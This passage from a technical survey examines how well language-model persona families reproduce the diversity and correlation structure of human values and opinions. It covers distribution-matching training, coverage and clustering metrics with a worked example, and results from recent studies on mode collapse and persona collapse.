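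Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to stop the default from collapsing. The developer chooses a target distribution q, which states how often each perspective should appear, and training adds a penalty of (1/η) · KL(p‖q), where p is the model's actual mix. If p₀ is the mix that ordinary reward training would produce, the best new mix is

p*(s) ∝ p₀(s)^(1−a) · q(s)^a, with a = β / (β + η)

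Within each perspective, the replies keep the relative probabilities that reward training would give them. In the bereavement example at β = 50, with a target of half secular and half religious replies, η = 1 lowers the secular share from 99.3% to 52%. A weaker penalty, η = 50, lowers it only to 92%.

The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses a judge model to place sampled replies on a seven-point scale. In two preliminary runs, the researchers rewarded one pole of one dimension and set a target mix of stances for another. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. The rewarded pole still came to dominate its dimension.

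To reduce sampling, this version matches the mix across all relevant questions together. A model could therefore meet the target by giving secular answers to every question about death and religious answers to every question about weddings, which would not help U7. Someone also still has to choose the target, and the researchers leave open whether the method preserves steerability.

### Does a base model hold more views, or only more wordings?

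Base models may cover more of the human range than post-trained models do. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open-weight base models with their post-trained versions. Each model had to write a human speaker's next turn in conversations from five collections. The paper compared these turns with human ones using MAUVE, which measures how closely two sets of texts occupy the same regions of an embedding space. A score of 1 means the sets are indistinguishable. On three collections, base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 and post-trained models scored well below that. The base models' replies to the same conversation also differed more from one another, in both meaning and wording.

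In one example, about planning a day out, the assistant asked how the user was. The person and the base model each said they were fine, while the post-trained model immediately listed its requirements, including outdoor seating. This difference concerns how people talk, not what they value, so a group of lifelike speakers could still all agree about religion.

Kang and colleagues also tried a tandem, in which the base model writes several candidate turns and a post-trained model picks one. This kept nearly all the base model's variety without any training, so it is easy to add to a persona family. The selecting model might still favour candidates that match its own values, which these measures would not detect.

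Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, offer a way to distinguish differences between individuals from noise. They asked each of 150 simulated people twice which colour they associated with each of 199 words. If one person's two answers differ as much as answers from two different people, the population amounts to one individual answering erratically. Real people were more consistent with themselves than with each other, and no model came close to the human pattern. Models trained on preferences were generally less diverse than their counterparts without that training. However, all the models were small, and most comparisons were between two kinds of post-trained model because the one true base model gave too many invalid answers. The design would work well for values. A tester can give every persona each request twice and check that answers vary more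 between personas than within them.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on opinions. Three base models and their post-trained versions answered 59 survey questions about the economy in their own words, as if in an interview, and a judge model sorted the answers into the survey's options. The average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.25 to 0.27 for the base models and 0.37 to 0.46 for the post-trained ones. But spreading the answers evenly over the options would also have scored 0.27, so much of the base models' advantage on this measure could come from answering almost at random.

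The differences between groups are more informative. The researchers had the models speak as members of six groups, such as Republicans or Protestants, and measured how far apart each pair of groups was. The base models' distances correlated with the human ones at 0.61 to 0.75 and were about 70% as large. Post-trained models mostly tracked the human pattern less well and made the groups about twice as far apart as they really are. Base models therefore hold some variety of opinion that depends on who is speaking, along with a good deal of noise. Post-trained models were generally better when asked to state what percentage of people would choose each option, so they still have much of the knowledge that they don't use in role-play.

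A base model's answers can vary more than those of real people. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave models short descriptions of World Values Survey respondents and divided the standard deviation of the models' answers by that of the respondents' real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the spreads match. The ratio was 1.22 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. After supervised instruction tuning, the first stage of its post-training, the ratio fell to 0.59, while accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. The base model had matched the real spread about equally well for Western and non-Western countries, but after tuning the ratio was 0.81 for Western countries and 0.43 for the others.

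A base model's range isn't an upper limit either. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that several open base models wrote less varied continuations than those in their training text. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that variety of meaning increased with size in base models but decreased with size in post-trained models. If that trend continues, experiments on small models could understate how much post-training narrows the largest ones.

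### Training on the spread of human answers

A developer can also train a model to match how a whole population answers. Jo (2026) did this in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 1,506 American opinion questions. The training minimised the cross-entropy, −Σ p(a) log q(a), where p(a) is the share of people who chose answer a and q(a) is the model's probability of that answer. The cross-entropy is lowest when q matches p.

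The closer match to human answers carried over to questions held back from training, where the average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting the temperature alone lowered it to 0.17. When Jo trained the model on one topic and tested it on another, the match improved for almost every pair of topics, most of all for related ones such as politics and trust in institutions. The side effects were harder to predict. Training on the opinion questions lowered the model's scores on a test of general knowledge. Training on answers from the game show *Family Feud* raised those scores, but the model began to tell jokes without punchlines.

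The training objective strongly affects how varied a model's answers are. When Ziaei rewarded each answer by its frequency among real respondents, the spread of a small Qwen model's answers fell from 0.73 of the human level to 0.21. Although this reward is based on the mix of human answers, it is highest when the model always gives the most common one. If people split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, a model that copies the split gets an average reward of 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, while one that always gives the most common answer gets 0.70.

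Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that narrowing isn't inherent in supervised fine-tuning. They measure diversity by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, which is 0.54 in the example just given. They prove that the gap between the model's chance and the population's is at most √KL(p‖q), so it must shrink to zero as the model learns the population's answers. Before fine-tuning, three of their four small models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human level, although too little data can leave a model's answers too similar or too varied.

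A model can produce the right amount of diversity but the wrong views. A model that reversed the example's proportions, to 10%, 20% and 70%, would also score 0.54. Similarly, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that on 22 new questions, fine-tuning brought the average variance of the simulated answers to 0.09, close to the human 0.10, but the full distributions still differed detectably from the human ones on at least 21.

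Ziaei gave models a harder test, answering for particular people on questions the models hadn't trained on. Each person's description placed them on the traditional and survival axes used in the invented example. The training data came from 15 questions in twelve countries, and the test used six other questions. Direct preference optimization raised one 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9%, but cut its spread from 0.64 to 0.50 of the human level. The spread was 0.70 to 0.87 in the five Western countries and only 0.11 in Nigeria.

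Part of this loss is unavoidable when a model gives its single best guess for each person, because people with the same description still differ. Ziaei estimates that perfect guesses would keep about 0.31 of the spread on average. The model's guesses for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya kept less than that, so they failed to reflect differences that the descriptions did contain. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less loss in a smaller model, which dropped from 0.73 to 0.68. This fits the argument by Skobelev and colleagues that the loss depends on the model, the data and the method.

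One of the six questions asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, while the real average in Kenya was 3.44. A developer may well want every persona to give that answer, but the same training also made answers less varied on questions where nobody had decided to exclude any answers.

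## Scoring how much of the human range the personas fill

By this stage the developer has placed people and personas in the value space. Comparing them takes several measures, because a persona family can fail by leaving some people out, by including personas that resemble nobody, or by consisting of hundreds of personas that barely differ.

| Measure | Failure it catches | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
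| Coverage | People with no persona near them | Personas that resemble nobody |
| In-boundary rate | Personas that resemble nobody | Personas crowded into one part of the human range |
| Hopkins statistic | Personas in tight clusters | A well-spread family in the wrong place |
| Local intrinsic dimension | Personas that differ in only a few independent ways | Personas that answer at random |
| Convex hull volume | Personas confined to a small region | Large gaps inside that region |
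| Dispersion | A large region with no persona in it | Smaller gaps that contain many people |

### Coverage and the in-boundary rate

Call the positions of the N people h₁ to h_N, the positions of the M personas p₁ to p_M, and the distance between two positions d. For a chosen radius r,

coverage = (number of people i with minⱼ d(hᵢ, pⱼ) ≤ r) / N

in-boundary rate = (number of personas j with minᵢ d(hᵢ, pⱼ) ≤ r) / M

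Coverage starts from each person and looks for a persona nearby. The in-boundary rate starts from each persona and looks for a person.

So far, the invented example has counted a user as covered if a persona was within one point on both axes. When all positions are whole numbers, a straight-line distance of up to 1.5 gives the same matches, and straight-line distance can be measured in any number of dimensions. The table shows each user's distance from the nearest persona.

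| User | Nearest of P1 to P4 | Nearest if P5 replaces P3 |
|---|---|---|
| U1, U4, U5 | 0 | 0 |
| U2, U3, U6 | 1 | 1 |
| U7 | 4.2 | 0 |
| U8, U9 | 3.6 | 1 |
| U10 | 5.4 | 5.7 |

P1 to P4 cover six of the ten users. Each persona is within 1.5 of at least one user, so the in-boundary rate is 1.0, as it would be if all four were at (7,7). Replacing P3 with P5 raises coverage from 60% to 90% and leaves the in-boundary rate at 1.0. No user loses coverage, because other personas already covered everyone near P3.

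The in-boundary rate falls only when a persona is far from every user. If the developer added a persona at (10,0), very secular and very concerned with security, the nearest user would be seven points away. The rate for P1 to P4 and the new persona would be 0.8, and coverage would stay at 60%.

Neither measure takes account of how common a view is, so both concern support and not density.

### Clusters, lines and gaps

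The other four measures describe the shape of the persona family and don't require a human reference, though it helps to calculate them for people too.

To find the Hopkins statistic, the tester drops random probe points into the smallest box that contains all the personas. Let w be the distance from a probe to the nearest persona, and u the distance from a persona to the nearest other persona. With equal numbers of probes and personas,

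H = Σw / (Σw + Σu)

H is about 0.5 if the personas are scattered at random. If they form tight clusters, most probes land in the gaps while each persona has a close neighbour, so H moves towards 1. If they form a regular grid, H moves towards 0.

Local intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent ways the personas differ. Along a line, looking twice as far from a persona finds twice as many neighbours. On a flat sheet it finds four times as many, and with D independent directions it finds 2ᴰ times as many. The estimate works back to D from the distances r₁ to r_k between a persona and its k nearest neighbours:

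D ≈ −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ / r_k))

Once P5 replaces P3, the four personas are at (2,2), (5,5), (7,7) and (8,8). They lie on a single line, so they differ in only one way although the space has two dimensions. U10, at (1,9), is 5.7 points from that line, so no persona added along it could be closer to U10 than that. A high dimension can also result from random answers. If every persona answered each question by rolling a die, the answers would vary independently and the dimension would be very high.

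In two dimensions, convex hull volume is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the personas. For P1 to P4, it is 1.5. Replacing P3 with P5 gives three more users a persona but reduces the area to zero, because the four personas then lie on a line. One outlier can also inflate the measure. The hull of the ten users has an area of 29.5 with U10 and 11 without, although the extra area contains no other users. Paglieri and colleagues, whose search for persona generators rewarded a large hull, warn that real human attitudes need not fill a convex region.

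Dispersion is the greatest distance from any point in the value space to its nearest persona. It is 7.1 both before and after the swap, because the corner at (10,0) is that far from its nearest persona in both cases. No user is near that corner. A developer can avoid counting such gaps by measuring only from places where people are, which in this example gives the distance from U10 to its nearest persona.

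### Other people miss people too

Even a perfect persona family would probably score below 100%, because a limited number of points can't be close to everyone. Suppose we draw four of the ten users at random and check how many of the other six are within 1.5 of at least one of those four. The chance that an undrawn user is that close is 88% for each of U1 to U4, 72% for U7 to U9, 44% for U5 and U6, and zero for U10. The average is 66%, so four real users would miss about a third of the others on average.

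Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, build this comparison into the score. They split the human sample at random into a reference half and a held-out half, and collect as many outputs from the model as there are held-out people. They then divide the model's coverage of the reference half by the held-out people's coverage of it:

relative coverage = model coverage / human-to-human coverage

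Relative coverage is 0.60 / 0.66, or 0.91, for P1 to P4, and 1.37 with P5 in place of P3. The ratio can exceed 1 because a developer can spread personas out on purpose, whereas people drawn at random often duplicate each other. The 0.91 overstates how well P1 to P4 do, because they miss U7, U8 and U9 every time, while four random people miss different users each time. A larger human sample would soon include someone like U7, U8 or U9, so relative coverage is most informative with large samples. The developer should also list which users the personas miss.

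There is a theoretical baseline as well. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, developed a version of coverage for testing image generators. It gives each person their own radius, which reaches to the k-th nearest other person. A person then goes uncovered only if their k nearest neighbours, counting people and personas together, are all people. If the personas come from the same population as the people, every order of neighbours is equally likely, so the expected score is

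1 − [(N−1)(N−2)…(N−k)] / [(M+N−1)(M+N−2)…(M+N−k)]

With equally large samples and k = 5, this is about 1 − 1/2⁵, or 97%. The result doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or the shape of the population, so a tester can calculate it before collecting any data.

Yang and colleagues tested five open-weight models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. They ran each at a low and a high temperature, making ten configurations. The tasks were to think of uses for a rope, list ten words as different in meaning as possible, and write short Harry Potter fan fiction. The researchers placed all responses in an embedding space and repeated the random split of the human responses into halves 50 times. For the rope and fiction tasks, they compared 2,000 model outputs with 2,000 human responses in each half. For the word lists, both numbers were 500.

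Held-out people covered about 89% of the reference responses on each task. The models averaged 35% for the rope, 39% for the word lists and 47% for the fiction. Yet 94–98% of the models' outputs fell within the human boundary, compared with 90–93% of the held-out people's. The models' outputs were more likely than the held-out people's to be close to some human response, as one would expect if they stayed near the middle of the human range. Raising the temperature increased average coverage for the rope from 21% to 50% but lowered the share of outputs within the boundary from 97% to 92%.

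The models received plain prompts and no personas, so these results describe their default range, not what a persona family could reach. The tasks also concern creativity rather than values. Part of the gap in fan fiction may arise because the models wrote complete stories to a set length, while the human texts were often excerpts written for an online community.

### How the radius and the sample size change the score

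Any persona family can reach 100% coverage if the radius is large enough. P1 to P4 cover 30% of the ten users at a radius of 0.5, 60% at 1.5, 80% at 4 and 100% at 5.5. Yang and colleagues set one radius for everybody, the median distance from a reference response to its 15th nearest neighbour in the reference half. The table shows relative coverage, averaged over the ten configurations, when they used other percentiles instead of the median.

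| Percentile used for the radius | Rope | Word lists | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 50th | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 75th | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 90th | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Dividing by the human score doesn't remove the effect of the radius. The models score below people in every row, but the gap ranges from slight to enormous. A claim that a model "covers 43% as much as people do" therefore means little without the radius. Raw coverage changed with two other embedding programs, but the models still did worse than people every time.

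The method of Naeem and colleagues adapts the radius to each person instead of using one for everyone, but this gives unusual people a very large radius because their neighbours are far away. With k = 2, U10's radius reaches to U5, 5.7 points away. P4 has the same position as U5, so U10 would count as covered by P4, a persona that shares neither their faith nor their strong attachment to autonomy. U7 is closer to P4, at 4.2 points, but would not count as covered. When Yang and colleagues tried individual radii, held-out people covered nearly 100% of the word lists and fan fiction, which left little room for the baseline to show differences.

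Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) show the same weakness with images and simple drawings in *The Fault in Our Metrics*. Coverage with individual radii was a perfect 1.00 for two sets of points arranged as clearly different pentagons. They also added noise to 5,000 images until the damage was easy to see, but coverage of the originals never fell below 0.99. They recommend reporting the nearest-neighbour distances, with no in-or-out test. In the invented example, the average distance from a user to the nearest persona is 2.0 for P1 to P4 and 1.1 once P5 replaces P3.

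A developer can also fix the share of people to be covered and solve for the radius. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) does something similar when it selects a small set of personas from a large pool by finding the smallest radius at which some set covers a target share of the pool. To cover 90% of the ten users, P1 to P4 need a radius of 4.2, and the set with P5 needs a radius of 1. The radius is easier to interpret than a coverage figure because it shows how poor a match the developer would have to accept.

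Human judgement is needed to tell whether a given distance matters to anyone, because none of these methods shows that. Yang and colleagues had two people and two language models compare 600 pairs of responses without knowing which had been counted as matches. They judged the model's nearest use for a rope to be clearly the same as the person's in 77% of the matches and 23% of the other pairs. The difference was much smaller for fan fiction themes, at 52% against 32%. A tester could run the same check for values by asking users whether a persona's reply expresses roughly their own view.

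Sample size also changes the result. These figures are for the rope task, using the configuration that did best on it, Ministral-8B at the higher temperature.

| Responses from each side | Coverage by people | Coverage by the model | Relative coverage | Relative coverage of the outermost 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63% | 33% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 83% | 53% | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 2,000 | 89% | 62% | 0.70 | 0.41 |

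With more responses, the model caught up overall but fell further behind on the least typical tenths of human responses. The best configuration for the other two tasks also declined on these least typical responses, from 0.33 to 0.24 for word lists and from 0.61 to 0.41 for fan fiction. A failure to reach unusual people can therefore go unnoticed in a test with few personas, because a small human sample also misses most of them.

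### The people at the edge

Yang and colleagues ranked the reference responses from central to peripheral by their distance from the average and from their neighbours. Both held-out people and the models covered peripheral responses less often than central ones, but the models' coverage fell much more. Among the outermost 30% of responses, held-out people covered 62–67%, depending on the task, while the best model configuration for each task covered 15–27%.

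With the same total number of outputs, a mixture of all ten configurations beat the best single one only on word lists, and by just one percentage point. The researchers then kept every output, which gave the models ten times as many responses as the held-out people. This pool still covered only 79–89% as much of the reference half as the people did. The models apparently miss many of the same responses, so switching between them may not help an unusual user much.

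The method identifies which responses the models missed, so researchers can read them. In the fan fiction, 89% of the passages that the best model reached named a character from the books, compared with 60% of those it missed. The missed passages more often included characters from outside the books and sentence fragments. For a persona family, researchers would read the choices and written comments of the people it misses. If those people resemble U7 to U9, the developer needs a more traditional persona, and if they resemble U10, one that separates tradition from security.

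### Ten models, 1,144 personas

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, applied several of these measures to personas. They call it persona collapse when personas with different descriptions give nearly the same answers. They wrote 1,144 descriptions, each listing 26 attributes such as age, country, politics, hobbies and personality traits. Each persona filled in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, judged 131 moral dilemmas and introduced itself in its own words. They compared the questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 Americans, measuring coverage with individual radii and k = 5.

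The ten models shown here are from an earlier version of the paper. The current version reports eight models, not including Claude Haiku 4.5, and gives the same range of coverage. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the trait levels in the descriptions and the personas' scores on the questionnaire.

| Source of the answers | Coverage | Local dimension | Hopkins statistic | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
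| Real people | | 14.4 | 0.57 | |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 5.4 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 0.55 | 6.5 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| HER-32B | 0.49 | 6.9 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 5.8 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
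| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Qwen3-4B reached most of the human range, but its personas differed in about half as many independent ways as people do. Personas from the other general-purpose models differed in even fewer. This low dimension means that answers to different questions move together. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) likewise reports that personas' social attitudes are more tightly linked than those of real Americans.

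The models in the last two rows fail in opposite ways. CoSER-Llama-8B chose the midpoint of the scale for 84% of its answers, which left its personas in tight clusters. MiniMax-M2-Her's personas were close to only 6% of real people, even though the model had the highest dimension and a Hopkins statistic of exactly 0.50, which would make it look like the most varied model by those two measures. Its personas also used all five answer options almost equally often and followed their descriptions poorly, much as they would if they answered at random.

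Role-play training lowered coverage in every comparison. Coverage was 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.16 for CoSER-Llama-8B, a version fine-tuned on literary characters. Qwen3-32B's coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56 after the same kind of fine-tuning and to 0.49 after reinforcement learning. MiniMax-M2's coverage was 0.55, and its role-play version's was 0.06. This is probably because such training rewards making a character vivid and consistent, without requiring a thousand characters to differ from each other as people do. Letting Qwen3-32B reason before answering made little difference to coverage.

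Xiao and colleagues' coverage figures don't support their other conclusion, that the models with the highest fidelity produce the most collapsed populations. The two models with the lowest coverage also have the lowest fidelity, and across all ten models the two measures have a positive rank correlation of about 0.6. The evidence that models exaggerate traits is much stronger. In every model with fidelity above 0.9, personas described as high in a trait differed from personas described as low in it by more than six standard deviations, and in MiniMax-M2 by 15.7. If a trait follows a bell curve, splitting real people at the median gives two halves that differ by only about 2.6. These models follow a description by exaggerating it, which would raise their scores on a test of each persona separately.

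The moral dilemmas come closer to testing values, and they put the models in nearly the reverse order from personality. CoSER-Llama-8B, whose personas were very uniform on personality, gave the widest range of answers of any model. On 17 of the 131 dilemmas, Qwen3-4B, which had the best coverage on personality, gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas. There were no human answers to compare with, so nobody can tell whether CoSER-Llama-8B's answers vary the way people's do. But a developer can't use a coverage score on personality to predict one on values.

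In their self-introductions, the personas mentioned their gender and country nearly nine times in ten, but their social class only about a quarter of the time, which suggests that personas can lose attributes such as class. Adding more detail to a description may not solve this. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that detailed profiles produced less distinct personas than profiles with two attributes.

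### How much of the gap comes from the test

Xiao and colleagues compared 1,144 personas with 2,058 people. If the personas were drawn from the same population as the people, they would cover about 89% of the people at k = 5, according to the formula of Naeem and colleagues, and 2,058 personas would cover 97%. The fair benchmark for the table is therefore 0.89, and Qwen3-4B reached 90% of it. The unequal sample sizes explain a good part of that model's shortfall but very little of the others'. More personas would raise all the scores somewhat, but the ten-fold pool of Yang and colleagues suggests that adding personas won't be enough to close the gap.

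A harder problem is that the human reference sample was American and the personas weren't drawn from that population. The researchers combined attributes from their list, removed 856 of the 2,000 combinations as incomplete or inconsistent, and placed the rest in various countries. Even a perfect simulation of a retired electrician in Chennai might give answers that few Americans would. The descriptions also gave personality traits as levels such as high or low, so some clustering in the answers could reflect those coarse labels.

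It would be fairer to give the models descriptions of the 2,058 real people. Xiao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B for an illustration. In it, the real people are spread out and their simulated counterparts form separate clumps, which suggests the clustering isn't only a product of the invented profiles. However, the illustration reduces 44 dimensions to two with a technique that can exaggerate the gaps between groups, and it covers only one model.

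All the models received the same 1,144 descriptions, so the range of scores from 0.06 to 0.80 and the drop after role-play training must come from the models rather than the sampling. The models' low dimension is harder to interpret. People answer some questions carelessly, and that noise raises the human figure of 14.4, so part of the difference may be that most models answer more consistently. Asking every question twice, as Murthy and colleagues did, would show how much of the difference this explains.

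The models in both studies are small or well behind the frontier of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how the best current models would score. Newer models may not do better, though. Yang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the larger models in a family, and the smallest model that Xiao and colleagues tested had the best coverage of personality.

### Accurate personas that are all alike

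*The Persona Fidelity Gap*, a paper listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, looks at what people buy instead of how they answer questionnaires. The researchers used a version of the Bradley–Terry model described earlier to place about 268,000 Amazon customers in a space of product preferences, based on their reviews. They then had two open-weight language models play shoppers and rate products, and placed those personas in the same space. Some personas were freely invented, while others were grounded, meaning that the prompt included a real customer's history.

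Grounding reduced, by a factor of about 30, one measure of the distance between the simulated and real populations. The grounded personas also ranked products well, with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.85, but they covered only 4.6% to 9.4% of real customers.

That low coverage figure should be judged against a baseline. If a tester compared 5,000 personas with all 268,000 customers at k = 5, even a perfect random sample of customers would score only 8.8% by Naeem and colleagues' formula. The similarity between personas is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how many there are. Within a group, the personas' preferences had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for matched real customers. The personas were more alike than the customers in all four sets of products.

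Personas can be this accurate and this uniform because people agree about a lot. Suppose that for every pair of products, 80% of customers prefer the same one. A thousand identical personas that always choose the popular product will be right 80% of the time and wrong about the customers with unusual tastes. Similarly, if eight of ten grieving users prefer a gentle reply to a brisk one, uniformly gentle personas would predict most choices correctly but offer nothing that suits the other two users.

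## Checking that personas combine values as people do

Personas can match a population's answers to every question in a survey and still combine those answers in ways that people rarely do. Suppose half of a population says that religion is important in their life, and half says that children should learn obedience. Half of the personas could also say yes to each question, yet pair the two answers differently from people.

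| Religion important? | Obedience important? | People | Personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40% | 25% |
| Yes | No | 10% | 25% |
| No | Yes | 10% | 25% |
| No | No | 40% | 25% |

A person's answers to the two questions agree 80% of the time, and a persona's agree 50% of the time. When the answers to each question split evenly, the correlation is the share of agreeing pairs minus the share of disagreeing pairs, so it is 0.6 for people and 0 for personas. Scoring each question separately would still give the personas a perfect score.

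The totals would also match under the opposite error, where each persona answers both questions the same way. No persona would then combine religious belief with doubts about obedience, as U10 might. The five invented personas come close to this. Their positions on the two axes have a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the ten users, or 0.95 if U10 is left out.

### Comparing correlations

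To extend this to a whole survey, a tester calculates the correlation between every pair of questions, once for people and once for personas, and compares the two grids. The correlation between matching entries shows whether the same pairs of questions go together in both groups. The root-mean-square error, a typical gap between matching entries, shows whether the correlations are equally strong.

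*Beyond Marginal Distributions* applies this to ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, using the small model Phi-3. In one method, the model was prompted to answer as a member of the group. The other used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model, each fine-tuned on posts from a Reddit forum where one of the groups answers questions. Each version answered 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times.

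On single questions, fine-tuning came closer than prompting to the real answers for eight of the ten groups. The prompted personas were too uniform, and the liberal persona gave the same answer all 500 times on 17 questions. But the fine-tuned models did worse than the prompted personas on the correlations.

| Source of the answers | Match on pairs of questions | Match on pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|
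| Fine-tuned models | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Prompted personas | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Randomly shuffled data would score about 0, so the fine-tuned models reproduced almost none of the human pattern. One possible reason is that each group had its own fine-tuned version, and these can drift apart, whereas a single model played all the prompted personas. Prompting was hardly a success either. (A preprint from January 2026 gave much higher scores for question pairs, 0.59 and 0.63, which the published version replaced.)

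These correlations compare group averages, so they show whether more religious groups also value obedience more, but not whether more religious individuals do. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) proves that shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a group leaves the score unchanged. Real survey data shuffled this way would score a perfect 1, even though each respondent would combine answers from different people.

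### Comparing whole respondents

Kumagae and Kaneko compare complete sets of answers instead. They measure how far each person's answers to 100 questions are from those of the nearest persona, then find the distance within which 95% of people have a persona. They divide this by the distance within which 95% of people have another person. A result of 1 means the personas are as close to people as another human sample would be.

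The study tested six models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B, on American answers to the World Values Survey and on the American National Election Studies. The prompts described each persona by up to eight attributes, such as age and income.

| Source of the answers | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random answers with human frequencies and pairwise correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |
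| Random answers with human frequencies only | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models after correcting the frequencies | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

The language models did worse than a program that drew every answer independently. Correcting how often they gave each answer, one question at a time, made them better than that program, so they do capture something about which answers go together. They still captured less than a second random program, which used a simple grid of correlations. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because both programs used data from the same people whose answers were used for scoring. Larger models narrowed the gap in most cases, and on the election survey GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the program that drew answers independently. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*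 (2026) mentions another study in which a correlation-based program matched the best language models.

Part of the problem was that each prompt in the test included at most three of the persona's earlier answers. Including all of them improved every model's results on both surveys. Asking each question in a separate conversation, with none of the earlier answers, is even riskier. If a hundred personas share the description "a woman in her thirties", nothing connects one persona's answer about religion to its answer about obedience. A detailed description of each persona, like those Paglieri and colleagues used, can connect them.

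### Links that are too strong

A detailed description can cause the opposite problem. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that on two questionnaires about work, the median model's answers spread about half as widely as people's. Answers to different questions were also too closely correlated, which merged qualities that people treat as distinct. The paper attributes these correlations partly to the narrow spread, but shrinking everyone's answers equally would leave the correlations unchanged. Its other explanation, that the model interprets a persona as pointing in one general direction and applies that direction to every question, is more convincing.

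Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, found a similar exaggeration when models simulated respondents to three surveys about misinformation. Belief in a false claim was more closely tied to willingness to share it for simulated respondents than it was for real people. The simulated respondents' answers also depended heavily on the attitudes in their profiles and hardly at all on their social networks, although networks mattered for real people.

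*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) suggests comparing how well a description predicts a persona's answers with how well it predicts the answers of people who fit it. People's answers depend partly on what comes to mind at that moment, so a description should leave a good deal unexplained. If it predicts the persona's answers much better than it predicts people's, the persona is too consistent to be a realistic stand-in.

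There is still little research on these questions. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, lists 23 studies that compare answers to single questions and only five that examine how answers to different questions relate to each other.

### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's theory predicts which values go together by arranging them in a circle, with compatible values such as tradition and conformity side by side and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity on opposite sides. People who rate one value highly tend to rate its neighbours highly and the opposite values lower.

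In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's answers within one conversation follow this pattern. They gave six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, all 57 items of Schwartz's revised questionnaire at once, 300 times for each type of prompt. They then mapped the values, placing strongly correlated ones close together, and measured how far this map differed from one based on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The table gives these differences for a temperature of 0.7. A difference of 0 would be a perfect match.

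| What the prompt added to the questionnaire | Average misfit | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.44–0.88 |
| Age, gender, job and hobby | 0.42 | 0.15–0.75 |
| A title and surname | 0.36 | 0.12–0.57 |
| A short description written by the model | 0.34 | 0.22–0.58 |
| One thing the persona values, such as obeying all rules and laws | 0.15 | 0.10–0.22 |

The last kind of prompt named a single value, but it affected the ratings of all the others. Values near it on the circle also got high ratings, and those on the far side got the lowest.

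All six models are now old, but the result has held up in newer ones. *Teaching Values to Machines*, which shares an author with the earlier study, found the circle in all seven models it tested, including Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. Using answers from a model with no value prompt to represent these people raised the average similarity to the human map from 0.79 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found a similar arrangement in a model's internal activity, which suggests that the pattern isn't due only to the questionnaire's wording.

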